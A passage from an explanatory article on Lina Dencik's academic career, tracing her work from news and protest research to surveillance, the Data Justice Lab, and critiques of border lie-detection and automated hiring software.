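# Lina Dencik's career, from politics and media research to the Data Justice Lab and Goldsmiths

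## What did Lina Dencik study, and what came before the work on data?

Lina Dencik is a media scholar who studies how data systems and artificial intelligence affect social justice. She co-founded the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, and is now Professor and University Research Leader in AI Justice at Goldsmiths, University of London.

Most of Dencik's recent work concerns datafication, which means turning social life and behaviour into data that computers analyse to make predictions or recommendations. She gave a similar definition in a 2025 interview in Goldsmiths' *€2.5 million project examines use of AI and platform providers*, and listed health, employment, policing, migration and welfare as areas where public bodies and companies now rely on such predictions. She came to this subject fairly late, after studying politics, then news, then protest movements.

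Grants shaped the later part of the career, so some of their vocabulary is useful from the start. A principal investigator is the researcher who leads a funded project and answers for it. The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, funds projects that a single principal investigator runs with a team. Two of its schemes matter here:

- **Starting Grants** go to researchers who are setting up their own independent team. Dencik won hers under the 2017 call. According to the text of that call posted by the University of Vienna, applicants needed a PhD between two and seven years old, and could receive up to €1.5 million over five years. (The window is about to widen: from 2027, as UKRO's *ERC Starting Grants* explains, people can apply at any time in the ten years after they defend the thesis.)
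- **Advanced Grants** go to established research leaders with a recognised record. The limit in the 2024 call, according to CORDIS's *ERC Advanced Grants*, was €2.5 million over five years.

Dencik's Starting Grant paid for DATAJUSTICE, a project that began at Cardiff in 2018 and studied data systems in migration, policing and work. Her Advanced Grant, awarded in 2025, pays for STATETECH, a project on technology providers and European welfare states.

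### Politics first, media second

Dencik's first two degrees were in politics. Her Cardiff University staff profile, *Professor Lina Dencik*, lists a BA in Politics and International Relations from Lancaster University (2003) and an MA in International Relations from Warwick (2004). From 2004 to 2008 she worked as a producer and director at Brook Lapping Productions, a London company that makes television documentaries. She first studied media academically in her PhD in Media and Communications at Goldsmiths.

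Cardiff University dates Dencik's PhD to 2011, but the Goldsmiths repository dates her thesis, *News Practices and Theories of Global Civil Society*, to 31 August 2010. The repository is the better authority on the thesis because Goldsmiths examined it. Dencik may have formally received the degree in 2011. Either date fell within the ERC's seven-year window. A British doctorate usually takes three years or more, so she probably started hers while still working in television.

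The posts that followed the television work overlapped at first, as they often do for people finishing a doctorate:

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | Visiting Tutor | Goldsmiths, University of London |
| 2009–2011 | Associate Lecturer | Oxford Brookes University and Bedfordshire University |
| 2011–2012 | Research Fellow, Centre for Media, Data and Society | Central European University, Budapest |
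| 2012–2016 | Lecturer | Cardiff University |
| 2016–2018 | Senior Lecturer | Cardiff University |
| 2018–2020 | Reader (the rank just below professor) | Cardiff University |
| From 2020 | Professor, until the move to Goldsmiths | Cardiff University |

All of Dencik's posts at Cardiff were in the university's journalism school. Her teaching there combined politics and media, the two fields she had trained in, with modules such as "Social Media, Politics and Society" for undergraduates and "Politics of Global Communication" for master's students. By 2015 she also directed the school's MA in Journalism, Media and Communication.

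### News and the idea of a global civil society

Dencik told Goldsmiths in a 2025 interview that her interest in AI and justice grew out of a long-standing concern with how "non-elites are able to influence and engage with decisions that govern their lives". Her early work supports this account. The abstract of her 2010 thesis also uses the term "non-elites" and gives them the same role in the argument.

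The thesis is about a theory from Dencik's first field. As globalisation moved power away from national parliaments, many scholars of international relations put their hopes in a "global civil society": citizens, campaign groups and other non-state actors who debate across borders and push back against an order run by states. For its supporters this was a description of how politics was changing and also a goal to work towards. Dencik argued that the theory depends on an account of the news media which its supporters mostly leave implicit. On that account, news does three jobs:

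- It makes people in different countries feel part of one political community, and so gives "global citizenship" a basis.
- It supplies what people need in order to argue about common problems in a "global public sphere".
- It represents "global public opinion", and through that opinion non-elites can influence those who govern.

If the news does not do these things, the theory would still describe a world in which ordinary people ought to have a say over global decisions, but it would lack the mechanism that gives them one.

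Dencik then treated the three jobs as claims that research could test. In *The Organisation of News*, a chapter of the book that came out of the thesis, Dencik (2012) asked how far the news is really global, whether it hosts a global debate, and whether developments in news, including online news, express anything like a global public opinion. Dencik studied three kinds of news organisation: an international broadcaster (BBC World News), a national and local newspaper (the *Los Angeles Times*), and two "alternative" sites that published work by their users (OhmyNews International and Groundreport). This was a reasonable choice of cases, because if the theory failed in these places, it would seem unlikely to succeed elsewhere. BBC World News has an explicit mission to give a global audience a global perspective, and user-written sites are supposed to let in people whom the established press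 leaves out.

The best-documented case is the BBC, which Dencik discussed at a conference in Hamburg in October 2010. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on the talk, *BBC World News and Global Civil Society* (2010), about 20% of the channel's stories dealt with continental Europe and another 18% with the United Kingdom. The views on air came mainly from established state actors. Dencik attributed this to the channel's use of news bureaux in strategic places and its traditional ideas of what counts as news.

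The geographic shares are fairly weak evidence on their own. A channel run from London will cover Britain, and 38% for Europe leaves well over half for everywhere else. The finding about whose views get aired matters more, because a broadcaster can report from every continent and still talk mostly to governments. Dencik returned to the case in *What global citizens and whose global moral order?* (2013) and added money to the explanation. She argued that what counts as "global" at the channel depends on editors' assumptions about the public interest, but increasingly also on resources and the rhetoric of a few powerful institutions.

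The alternative sites did not support the theory either. OhmyNews International was the global offshoot of a South Korean site, and Dencik's article *Alternative news sites and the complexities of 'space'* examines the site's trouble moving from a domestic setting to a global one. In the thesis, Dencik went further and argued that such sites may let more people publish but make public debate more private and fragmented, without bringing people into a common conversation.

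In all the cases, Dencik found that news practices still reflected a world of nation-states and the activities of a narrow group of political and social elites. The book, Dencik's *Media and global civil society* (2011), which carries a 2012 copyright date, makes the same argument. Its last chapter, Dencik's *A Liberal Paradox* (2012), partly criticizes international relations scholars for building a theory on an idea of the media without looking at how journalists produce news. Dencik, who had two degrees in politics and had spent four years in television, wanted much closer contact between international relations and media research.

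Four news organisations are a small base for conclusions about "the media", and Dencik studied them when social media were still fairly new. It is safer to conclude that supporters of global civil society took certain facts about news for granted, and that Dencik did not find them in the places where they should have been easiest to find.

### Workers and protesters on commercial platforms

According to Bruns, Dencik ended the Hamburg talk by asking whether the answer was simply to fix the news, or whether people needed other ideas of democracy and resistance. After she moved to Cardiff, her work explored both possibilities for a while. Goldsmiths' list of her publications includes a 2013 report, written with nine others for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, on the breadth of opinion in the BBC's output. Her two books of 2015, however, are about resistance.

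In *Worker Resistance and Media* (2015), Dencik and Peter Wilkin studied how migrant and low-wage workers organise and what digital media do for them. They covered four campaigns: Justice for Janitors in the United States, Justice for Cleaners in Britain, Fast Food Forward in the United States, and the movement of domestic workers in Hong Kong and Singapore. In the acknowledgements, they thank Cardiff for a grant that paid for the fieldwork in South East Asia, and a New York branch of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, for hosting them.

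Dencik and Wilkin argued, against the enthusiasm of the time, that workers' power still comes mainly from industrial action. They considered social media and press work useful, but argued that unions that concentrate on social media often weaken that power. The most telling case is Fast Food Forward, which press coverage presented as a spontaneous movement that had spread from below through social media. Dencik and Wilkin described how a large union, the Service Employees International Union, had set out to build it. They also found that social media had not overcome the barriers to forming unions among domestic workers.

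A reviewer in the journal *Work, Employment and Society* welcomed *Worker Resistance and Media* as a counterweight to the hype, but had serious doubts about its methods, which the book covers in about eight lines. The research consisted of slightly over 40 interviews, with activists, union members, academics, journalists and others, and one day of observation at Fast Food Forward. Only a single quotation supported the contentious claim that the fast-food campaign really aimed to raise the minimum wage for federal contract workers. The reviewer also questioned the main conclusion, suggesting that small strikes by cleaners may have worked because they embarrassed employers, and that workers in such a weak position may not have the power to win by striking in the traditional way.

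That last objection seems right, and it matters for Dencik's larger concern. If cleaners win by embarrassing an employer in public, then the media contribute more to the win than the book allows. The case against a spontaneous online uprising is stronger, because it requires only good evidence that a union did the organising.

The other book of 2015, *Critical perspectives on social media and protest*, collected twelve chapters by different scholars. Dencik and Leistert (2015) started from the fact that protest movements had come to depend on commercial platforms, which offer cheap ways to reach many people. They asked what it means for a grassroots movement when a corporation owns the place where it organises. The contributors wrote about censorship, surveillance, the pace that platforms impose on politics, and conflict inside movements. Three of them, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano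 Treré, later became Dencik's colleagues in the Data Justice Lab. Dencik's own chapter was on the "new authenticity" of protest. The media scholar Tim Markham, who reviewed the volume with two others, cited her for a point close to the one about Fast Food Forward, that what researchers see on social media is not necessarily an authentic expression of political reality.

Markham (2016), in *Review essay*, admired the range of the three books and the editors' attention to political context, but thought that some of the research in them confirmed theories without testing them. He found Redden's chapter well argued, but thought its premises made its conclusions inevitable. He also criticized the near-total absence of right-wing movements, with nothing on the Tea Party, the Front National or Ukip. And he objected that several contributors moved too quickly from the fact that people adapt to platforms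 companies design for profit to the claim that the logic of capitalism governs how they think and act. Markham did not single out Dencik's chapter for these criticisms, but the gap on right-wing movements does count against the volume as a whole, because their supporters often see themselves as non-elites too.

Surveillance was already part of this work. The last main chapter of *Worker Resistance and Media* covers how states and companies watch and manage activists online, including the firms that monitor campaigners as a risk to their brands. Dencik and Wilkin discuss both a "techno-legal response" to surveillance and a possible response from organised labour. By 2016 surveillance had become her main line of research. In *Lina Dencik*, a biography for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, her general focus was still globalisation and resistance, but her current research was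 on the politics of surveillance and on what "data-driven processes" mean for social and economic justice.

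## How did research on surveillance lead to the Data Justice Lab?

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting data in bulk on ordinary people's communications, much of it from commercial internet companies. In an interview with INEQ (2020), the University of Helsinki's research initiative on inequality, Dencik said that the leaks had mostly not surprised her. In her view, the leaks made clear the scale of the surveillance and how far it relied on a business model of collecting data about people to profile and target them.

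Two projects at Cardiff followed, one on how British institutions and the public responded to mass surveillance and the other on how the police use social media data.

### Resigned to surveillance

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, funded the project "Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society" (DCSS), with Arne Hintz as principal investigator. According to *Digital citizenship and surveillance society* (Hintz, 2017), the project ran from October 2014 to July 2016 and had four strands: policy, technology, civil society and news media. The DCSS project website lists Dencik as one of five investigators, who worked at Cardiff, Oxford and Delft.

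Dencik's main articles from the project came from the civil society strand. For *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, Dencik and Cable (2017) ran ten focus groups with 52 people. The groups differed in age, income, ethnicity and region. The researchers told people beforehand only that the discussion would be about digital media, so that nobody would stay away for lack of knowledge.

Participants knew little about the Snowden leaks, and some confused Snowden with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange. After hearing a summary of the leaks, most thought the documents were in the public interest, and many were uneasy about how much the state collected. But few, if any, used encryption or other tools against surveillance. People thought surveillance was everywhere and they could do little to change it, so they watched what they wrote. One young Muslim woman had been scared to google ISIS when it was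 in the news, in case someone concluded she was going to Syria.

Dencik and Cable called this condition "surveillance realism". They adapted the term from "capitalist realism", the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's name for the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. People can have that sense while seeing capitalism's faults, just as they can dislike surveillance and still find it hard to imagine a society organised differently. Dencik and Cable concluded that the quiet reaction in Britain was a sign of resignation rather than consent.

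The evidence for that conclusion is somewhat mixed. Many participants also thought that surveillance was justified against terrorism and crime, which looks like partial consent. Dencik and Cable acknowledged that 52 people cannot show how common each attitude was in the country. Still, the discussions are a good reason not to treat a lack of protest as approval.

### What the police do with tweets

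Dencik led the second project, with funding from the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Media Democracy Fund (repository record for *Managing 'Threats'*). In *Managing 'Threats'*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2015) studied how British police use social media to deal with "domestic extremism and disorder". The label has no clear definition. It once meant radical animal rights activists, but the police have since applied it much more widely.

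The team interviewed five senior members of the police, including the head of social media intelligence at a national counter-terrorism command. They also tried to imitate police practice by collecting tweets about three London protests in 2015 (against austerity, against an arms fair and in support of refugees) and searching them for threatening words, organisers and influential accounts.

The police had come to this work late, largely after the 2011 riots. They bought software that companies had often designed for marketing, and they had no part in designing the algorithms. Before a protest, they looked for words such as "knife" or "flares", estimated how many people would come, and tried to identify organisers and "influencers". The results could lead them to arrest people in advance or change tactics on the day. Officers stressed that they combined the software with other intelligence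 and their own professional judgement.

The tools came from marketing, where an account that many people repost is valuable to advertisers. Its owner may have nothing to do with organising a march, but Dencik and colleagues found that the police did not always distinguish influencers from organisers. An officer's judgement can correct such mistakes, but it can also introduce the officer's own biases, which then look like the output of neutral analysis.

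These findings are based mostly on what the police chose to tell the researchers, who had no access to the software, so they are better evidence of how officers understood the tools than of how well the tools worked.

The project also led Dencik to concerns beyond privacy. Most of the posts were public, though one interviewee said that the police now treated monitoring someone's public posts as surveillance that needs authorisation. Even with that safeguard, the police were making decisions about people based on predictions. In *Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent*, Dencik, Hintz and Carey (2017) described this as part of a wider shift from "reactive" to "proactive" government.

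### Data justice as a bridge

Dencik and her colleagues first proposed data justice in response to a problem among activists. For the ESRC project, they interviewed 11 activists in 2015 from groups such as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, Stop the War and the Muslim Council of Wales. *Towards data justice?* (Dencik, Hintz and Cable, 2016) compared what these activists did with the two main forms of resistance after Snowden, which were encryption and legal or policy campaigns for privacy.

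Most of the activists supported such efforts but left them to others. Only Greenpeace overhauled its communications straight after the leaks. Some others lacked the skills or the money. Several thought encryption was for people with something to hide and did not suit a movement that wanted to be open. The activists also depended on data themselves. ACORN, which organises people over housing, used a campaign program that pulls in supporters' profiles from Facebook and Twitter.

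Dencik and colleagues called this a "disconnect" between people who worried about technology and people who worried about social justice. Their choice of interviewees made this finding more likely, because they deliberately left out digital rights groups and technical staff. A division of labour is also not always a problem, since a housing campaign has limited time, and the researchers accepted that activists must set priorities. But the sample suited the question of whether concern had spread beyond the specialists, and in these groups it mostly had not.

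To connect the two kinds of activist, they proposed data justice, an approach that judges uses of data by their effect on social justice and inequality as well as on privacy and efficiency. On this view, a trade union should care about data because data systems change how employers treat workers, not just because someone might read the union's emails. A US consumer group had already been using the name Data Justice since 2015. They could only hope that the idea would bring these activists together.

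### The founding of the Lab

*Towards data justice?* came out in November 2016. The Data Justice Lab officially launched at Cardiff on 17 March 2017 with an event called "Social Justice in an Age of Datafication". According to Digital Asia Hub, a day of workshops came before the keynote lectures. The speakers were Virginia Eubanks of the think tank New America, Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub, and Steven Renderos of the Center for Media Justice, a US campaign group.

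Dencik gave an earlier date in her 2025 interview with Goldsmiths, where she spoke of co-founding the Lab "back in 2016". She did not explain what happened that year, but she may have meant when the founders decided to set it up. Her 2019 slides, *The politics of data-driven governance*, give March 2017 as the "public launch", so the two dates need not conflict.

The Lab had three co-directors, and Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017) names the earlier research that each of them brought:

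- **Lina Dencik** brought "Managing Threats".
- **Arne Hintz** brought "Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society".
- **Joanna Redden** brought her work on "Social Media and Big Data", a project of the Infoscape Research Lab.

They set out to study what social justice means in an age of datafication, how data systems affect particular communities, how big data changes government and politics, and what people can do about it. Emiliano Treré, who had contributed to Dencik's 2015 book on protest, later became the fourth co-director. According to IPIE's *Emiliano Treré*, he had taught at a university in Mexico, and much of his research is on digital activism in Latin America.

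The ESRC project also led to a book, *Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* (2018), by Hintz, Dencik and Karin Wahl-Jorgensen. Many scholars had celebrated digital citizenship as something people do by organising online, reporting news and claiming rights. In Society Now's *Public resigned to data collection and surveillance* (2017), Hintz described how the project had changed this view. Citizens act through digital media, but governments and companies also profile and categorise them by their data, which affects how they can take part in society.

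### What the Lab means by data justice

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, gave a compact account of the idea. The debate after Snowden set security and efficiency on one side against privacy on the other. They thought that this left out most of what matters, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data systems do more than watch individuals. They sort people into groups, and organisations then treat the groups differently.
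2. The burdens fall mostly on people who are already poor or marginalised. Talk of "mass" surveillance hides this, because it suggests that everyone is in the same position.
3. Each system also depends on a view of what the problem is. A program that predicts benefit fraud, for example, starts from the assumption that fraud by claimants is the thing to look for.
4. So the place to start is the injustice and the people who live with it. The remedy may have little to do with data.

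SyRI, a data-driven system in the Dutch welfare sector, is a useful example, because campaigners challenged it in court. Here is how the two kinds of objection to a system that flags people for possible benefit fraud would differ:

| Someone concerned with privacy asks | Someone concerned with data justice asks |
|---|---|
| Did people know about this use of their records, or agree to it? | Why is the state looking for wrongdoing among people on benefits? |
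| Is the state collecting more than it needs? | Which groups does the system flag most, and have officials singled them out before? |
| Who can see the records, and for how long? | What happens to people after the system flags them, and can they fight it? |
| Which safeguards would make the system acceptable? | Should the system exist at all, and who gets to decide? |

A government could address every privacy concern and still direct all its suspicion at poor people, which is the main reason for having a separate idea of data justice. But the SyRI case suggests that privacy and data justice shouldn't be separated too sharply. A coalition of welfare and digital rights groups won the case on human rights grounds, so an established legal argument was enough to stop a system that data justice scholars oppose for broader reasons.

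### Principles or critique?

Other scholars use the same term differently. The best-known alternative comes from Linnet Taylor, who in 2017 proposed data justice as a set of principles for governing data. As Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero summarise it, Taylor's framework has three pillars:

- **Visibility:** people have an interest in being seen and represented in data, and also in staying out of it.
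- **Engagement with technology:** people should be able to choose whether to take part.
- **Antidiscrimination:** data systems should not treat people unfairly, including in ways that are new.

Taylor's approach allows that data can do good as well as harm, and it gives regulators something to apply. The Lab's directors have been more doubtful that anyone can make individual data systems just. In *Exploring Data Justice* (2019), Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Treré suggested that "data justice" might be an oxymoron, because data is so central to present inequalities of power. Treating it as a goal could legitimize unjust arrangements. They preferred to use it as a form of critique, though they accepted that others see it as an ideal that can guide reform.

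Each use has a drawback. Principles can turn into a checklist that a harmful system passes. Critique avoids that danger but is little help to an official who must soon decide whether to buy software. In practice the two camps hold fairly similar views. Dencik and Taylor wrote together in 2020 about the weaknesses of corporate data ethics, and both think that individual privacy is too narrow a frame.

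### Whose data, and where?

A further criticism is that early data justice research was mostly Anglo-European. This is a fair description of the Lab's beginnings, since both of the Cardiff projects behind it were about the United Kingdom. In *Exploring Data Justice*, the directors objected to a "very US-focused debate" and called for more research on other places. Their first example was Europe, which does little to answer the criticism, but they also called for research on Asia, Africa and Latin America, and for attention to ways of thinking about data that Western scholarship tends to ignore.

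The article introduced a journal issue drawn from the Lab's first conference, which brought over 200 people to Cardiff in May 2018. The issue partly addressed the criticism. In one of its eight articles, Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people in India who relied on subsidised food. The government had tied the food scheme to Aadhaar, its biometric database of the population, to make the scheme more effective. Masiero and Das found that this created new legal, design and informational injustices. Dorothy Kidd's article was about Indigenous groups who draw their own maps to contest mining and other extraction on their land.

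The four directors then wrote *Data Justice* (2022), the first volume in a series that the Lab edits for Sage. According to the Lab's home page, the book covers the data economy, politics, policy, citizenship, activism, and global and local impacts. The range of the research has widened, but Dencik's own examples still come mainly from Europe, as she acknowledges in her most recent restatement of the idea of data justice.

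### Putting the collective at the centre

That restatement is *'Rescuing' data justice?*, in which Dencik (2025) argued that the idea had succeeded in a form she did not want. Governments, companies and campaigners now all talk about the social harms of data. But they mostly turn those harms into problems for individuals, with solutions that suit the market. Her evidence comes from three places:

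- **Law:** the EU's data protection regulation gives rights to each "data subject", and its AI Act treats injustice largely as a risk to manage while a European market for AI grows.
- **Industry:** technology companies wrote ethics codes and looked for "bias" in their datasets, which kept attention away from their business models. Some later cut their ethics teams.
- **Civil society:** campaigners often put privacy and free expression ahead of poverty and racism, partly because that is what gets them a hearing.

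Dencik took the idea of a rescue from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. John Rawls had applied principles of justice mainly to public institutions, and Cohen replied that justice also depends on how people treat one another outside them. Dencik combined Cohen's argument with a Marxist tradition that criticises exploitation and a feminist one that starts from people's experience of oppression. She concluded that data justice should be about groups and their relations.

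The best support for her view is a point she takes from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, that data is relational, meaning that what an organisation learns from some people affects how it treats others like them. A worker who refuses to share data may still be subject to a system built on colleagues' data, so individual consent does not determine whether the system is fair. Viljoen proposes democratic control over what data is used for.

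Dencik's most practical examples come from the workplace. Employees are better placed to deal with data systems in countries such as Germany and Sweden, where they have a formal say in how firms run. Many unions are also putting more effort into organising and less into data rights alone. Dencik and Peter Wilkin made a similar case for industrial action in 2015.

The argument is harder to apply where no such organisation exists. Benefit claimants and asylum seekers have no works council, so an individual right enforceable in court may be their only protection. Dencik accepts that rights have done some good, and mentions the SyRI case herself. She is more convincing on why individual rights are not enough than on who would speak for the collective, or what should happen when its members disagree.

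Her co-directors share this interest. The Lab's third conference, in June 2023, was titled "Collective Experiences in the Datafied Society", according to Cardiff University's *Rewatching the Data Justice Conference* (2023). In 2025, all four wrote a journal article on collectivity in data governance.

### The Lab today

The Lab now spans several universities. The *Data Justice Lab* entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a register of British research centres, lists it at Cardiff, with Goldsmiths, Western University in Canada and the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain among its partners. The spread partly follows the directors' moves. Hintz is still at Cardiff, but Dencik has gone to Goldsmiths, and Treré now works at Santiago, according to CiTIUS, a research centre there.

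The Data Justice Conference is still held in Cardiff. Cardiff University's *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026) reports that about 200 scholars, some from South America and East Asia, came to the fourth one on 1 and 2 June 2026. The theme was "The Datafied State". In a keynote, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that it matters less whether ChatGPT is "good" than whether the unaccountable power of the companies behind such systems is good for society.

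## What did the Cardiff grants pay for, and what did the research find?

Dencik's staff page at Goldsmiths names four funded projects from her years with the Lab in Cardiff. She led two of them and shared the other two with colleagues in the Lab:

| Project | Funder | Dates | Dencik's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATAJUSTICE | European Research Council | 2018–2023 | Principal investigator |
| Data Scores as Governance | Open Society Foundations | 2018 | Shared with Hintz and Redden |
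| Towards Democratic Auditing | Open Society Foundations | From December 2018; final report in July 2022 | Shared with the Lab's other directors |
| Advancing Data Justice in the Future Generations (Wales) Act | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, through a research network | 2021 | Principal investigator |

### DATAJUSTICE

Dencik's Starting Grant was worth about €1.4 million (grant 759903), and the Data Justice Lab advertised two PhD posts to start in February 2018. The project examined the Lab's founding question, what social justice means in an age of datafication. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it was to combine research on the experiences of particular communities, the technology itself, policy on digital and social rights, and the new social divisions that come with datafication.

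The project needed people from several fields. Its website lists Philippa Metcalfe, who had done fieldwork with migrant solidarity groups in Greece and wrote her PhD on borders and asylum, and Fieke Jansen, who wrote hers on policing. Javier Sánchez-Monedero, a computer scientist, examined the systems, and Jędrzej Niklas, a lawyer, worked on human rights and the state. According to Cardiff University's project page, the team planned interviews, focus groups, design sessions and "black-box testing", in which researchers study what a system does without seeing its code.

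The team began with a reading group on theories of justice. In *A conceptual framework for approaching social justice in an age of datafication*, Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe (2018) used two ideas from the group. One was the philosopher Nancy Fraser's "abnormal justice", a condition in which people disagree about what justice concerns, who has a claim to it and how to settle disputes. Data systems raise all three problems because it is unclear whether data is a thing that individuals can own, whose laws apply when a system crosses borders, and whether a mathematical test of fairness can settle an argument about bias.

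The other idea came from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who thought that justice was about domination and oppression as well as how a society distributes goods, and that theorists should start by listening to the groups who suffer them. So Dencik and colleagues built the project around three groups: refugees and asylum seekers, minorities whom the police target, and low-paid workers. The project's final report describes the fieldwork in each area:

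- **Asylum:** the team worked in the UK and Greece. They studied fingerprinting and Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, as well as everyday technologies such as mobile phones and cash cards.
- **Policing:** in the Netherlands, Belgium and the UK, they studied tools that assess risk and tools that recognise people, including software that identifies speakers by voice.
- **Work:** in Greece, the Netherlands and the UK, they studied automated hiring and the use of algorithms to manage staff in call centres and postal work.

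The final report gives three main findings. First, marginalised and disadvantaged groups often experience data systems as particularly harmful, though the causes usually go well beyond the technology. Second, institutions use data systems differently, depending on their history, policy aims and the economic interests involved. Third, debates about justice and technology favour individual rights over collective and socioeconomic ones, a criticism Dencik later developed in *'Rescuing' data justice?*.

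The team chose to study disadvantaged groups, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what data systems do to them than of how these groups compare with everyone else. The second finding raises a problem for some broad claims about datafication, including some made by data justice scholars. If so much depends on the institution, a result from the Greek asylum system may not hold for a Dutch police force.

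The report also warned that public services were coming to depend on technology companies, which is now the subject of STATETECH.

### A lie detector for the border

The most detailed technical study from DATAJUSTICE is about iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up checks on people entering the EU by land. The EU gave iBorderCtrl €4.5 million under Horizon 2020, the research programme that also funded DATAJUSTICE. Its most controversial part was software that would film travellers as they answered questions and look for signs of lying in their faces. A border guard would interview anyone the software flagged. The plans included pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

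Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, used the project's website and its developers' published papers to work out how they had built and tested the lie detector:

1. The developers filmed 32 people in a laboratory as they answered 13 questions about their identity and luggage. Some played honest travellers. Others had a false identity and a suitcase with a packet of soap powder that stood in for drugs.
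2. Software divided the video into short segments and described each with 38 numbers, for things like a blink of the left eye or a reddening face. This produced 86,586 examples.
3. A neural network learned to sort the examples into "truthful" and "deceptive".
4. To test it, the developers trained the network on 30 of the participants and tried it on the other two, one honest and one lying. They did this nine times with different pairs.

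On average, the network classified the liars correctly about 74% of the time and the honest participants about 76%. But its accuracy on the liar was 100% in five of the nine rounds and 10% in another. When the developers tested it on people it had been trained on, accuracy rose to about 95%.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik thought the network was very likely overfitting, meaning it had learned the peculiarities of its training data rather than a general pattern. The 86,586 examples came from only 32 people, 22 of them men and 22 of them white Europeans. With so few people, a network can learn to recognise how those individuals behave on camera without learning anything about how people lie.

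There were earlier problems too. The developers assumed that lying causes certain emotions, that these emotions cause tiny facial movements, and that a lie indicates guilt. Reviews of research on lying suggest that judging people by non-verbal behaviour works little better than chance. One explanation is that honest people also try hard to look honest when an interview matters. The cameras also recorded 30 frames a second, while researchers typically use about 200 to capture such brief facial movements.

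Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik then asked what would happen if the software worked as well as its developers reported. They used Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely something is after a test result, which takes into account how common it was to begin with. Suppose that 1,000 people cross the border and 5% of them lie:

| | 50 liars | 950 honest travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags them | 37 | 232 |
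| Software lets them pass | 13 | 718 |

The chance that a flagged traveller is lying is 37 ÷ (37 + 232), or about 14%. If only one traveller in 1,000 lies, the chance falls to 0.3%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if at least a quarter of all travellers are lying.

This is the strongest part of the article because it uses the developers' own figures. The 5% is an illustration, since the project's documents did not give a rate, but the conclusion holds for any plausible rate. Someone could still defend the system by comparing it to medical screening, where a positive result leads to a better test rather than straight to treatment. That defense would work if the second check were quick and fair. Here, the second check is an interview with a guard who already has a reason to be suspicious, and the software would also let about a quarter of the liars through.

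Their political conclusion is harder to establish. They argued that since such systems do not do what their makers claim, researchers should ask what role the systems play in managing populations. That question is worth asking, but iBorderCtrl could also have been just a bad research project. Governments had already paid for lie detectors that did not work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, spent £2.4 million on a voice-based one before deciding it was not useful.

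As of October 2024, no lie detectors or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), which describes iBorderCtrl as a pilot. The poor test results, the bad publicity and the academic criticism could all have contributed to this.

### Software that promises fairer hiring

The other study concerns companies that sell hiring software partly as a way to reduce discrimination. For *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019) examined three products in use in Britain. (Lilian Edwards is a legal scholar, then at Newcastle.) They read the companies' patents, white papers and marketing, and in one case some source code:

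- **Pymetrics**, from the US, has candidates play games that measure traits such as willingness to delay gratification. It then compares them with an employer's top performers.
- **HireVue**, also from the US, scores candidates on games and automated video interviews, including how they speak as well as what they say.
- **Applied**, from the UK, does not score candidates itself. It hides their identities, has several people mark each part of an application, and shows employers how different groups fare at each stage.

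The two American companies check their software against the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which the least successful group should pass at least 80% as often as the most successful one. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. When HireVue's software fails this check, the company removes the features responsible and trains it again. In HireVue's example, the best staff in a technical support job speak slowly, but men do so more often than women, so the software should ignore speaking speed.

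This can catch some discrimination, but Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues pointed out several gaps. The software learns what a good employee looks like from people the company has already hired and rated highly, so it can reproduce past managers' preferences. If it has no data on people the company rejected, nobody can check how many good candidates it turns away. Pymetrics tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity separately, which could miss a problem that specifically affects Hispanic women, for example. The tests that the companies had published did not cover social class or disability.

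British law has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule. Under the Equality Act 2010, a tribunal compares how a practice affects people with and without a protected characteristic, but no fixed ratio proves discrimination. The employer can also defend the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, a judgement that seems very hard to program into software. A product can therefore pass the American test and still leave a British employer open to a claim.

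Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues thought data protection law might protect candidates better. The EU's data protection regulation, which also applied in Britain, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation can make such decisions with the person's explicit consent, but regulators doubt that people can consent freely when a job is at stake. The three researchers concluded that fully automated hiring was plausibly illegal in the EU.

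They also gave good reasons why this may not help much. Few employers seem to leave the decision entirely to software, and an employer might avoid the rule just by having a manager approve the software's choices without much thought. An employer with thousands of applicants could also argue that automation is necessary.

The paper, by Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues, won the award for best interdisciplinary paper at the 2020 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Barcelona.

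Both studies relied on documents, without access to a working system. The documents were enough to show that iBorderCtrl's developers had not proved their claims, and that two American companies had designed their checks around American law. But they could not show how many people a product wrongly rejected, or whether recruiters followed its advice. Relying on documents also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues looked at other British products, but those companies either did not claim to reduce bias or published too little to analyse. The product descriptions date from 2019, and companies can change this kind of software quickly. The researchers wanted to study the experiences of employers and candidates next.

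### Data Scores as Governance

Dencik, Hintz and Redden ran this project together, according to Bot Populi, a site that published a text drawn from it. They spent 2018 finding out where British public services used data to categorise people or predict their behaviour, a practice they called "citizen scoring". A parliamentary committee had recommended that the government publish a list of its algorithms, but none existed by mid-2019.

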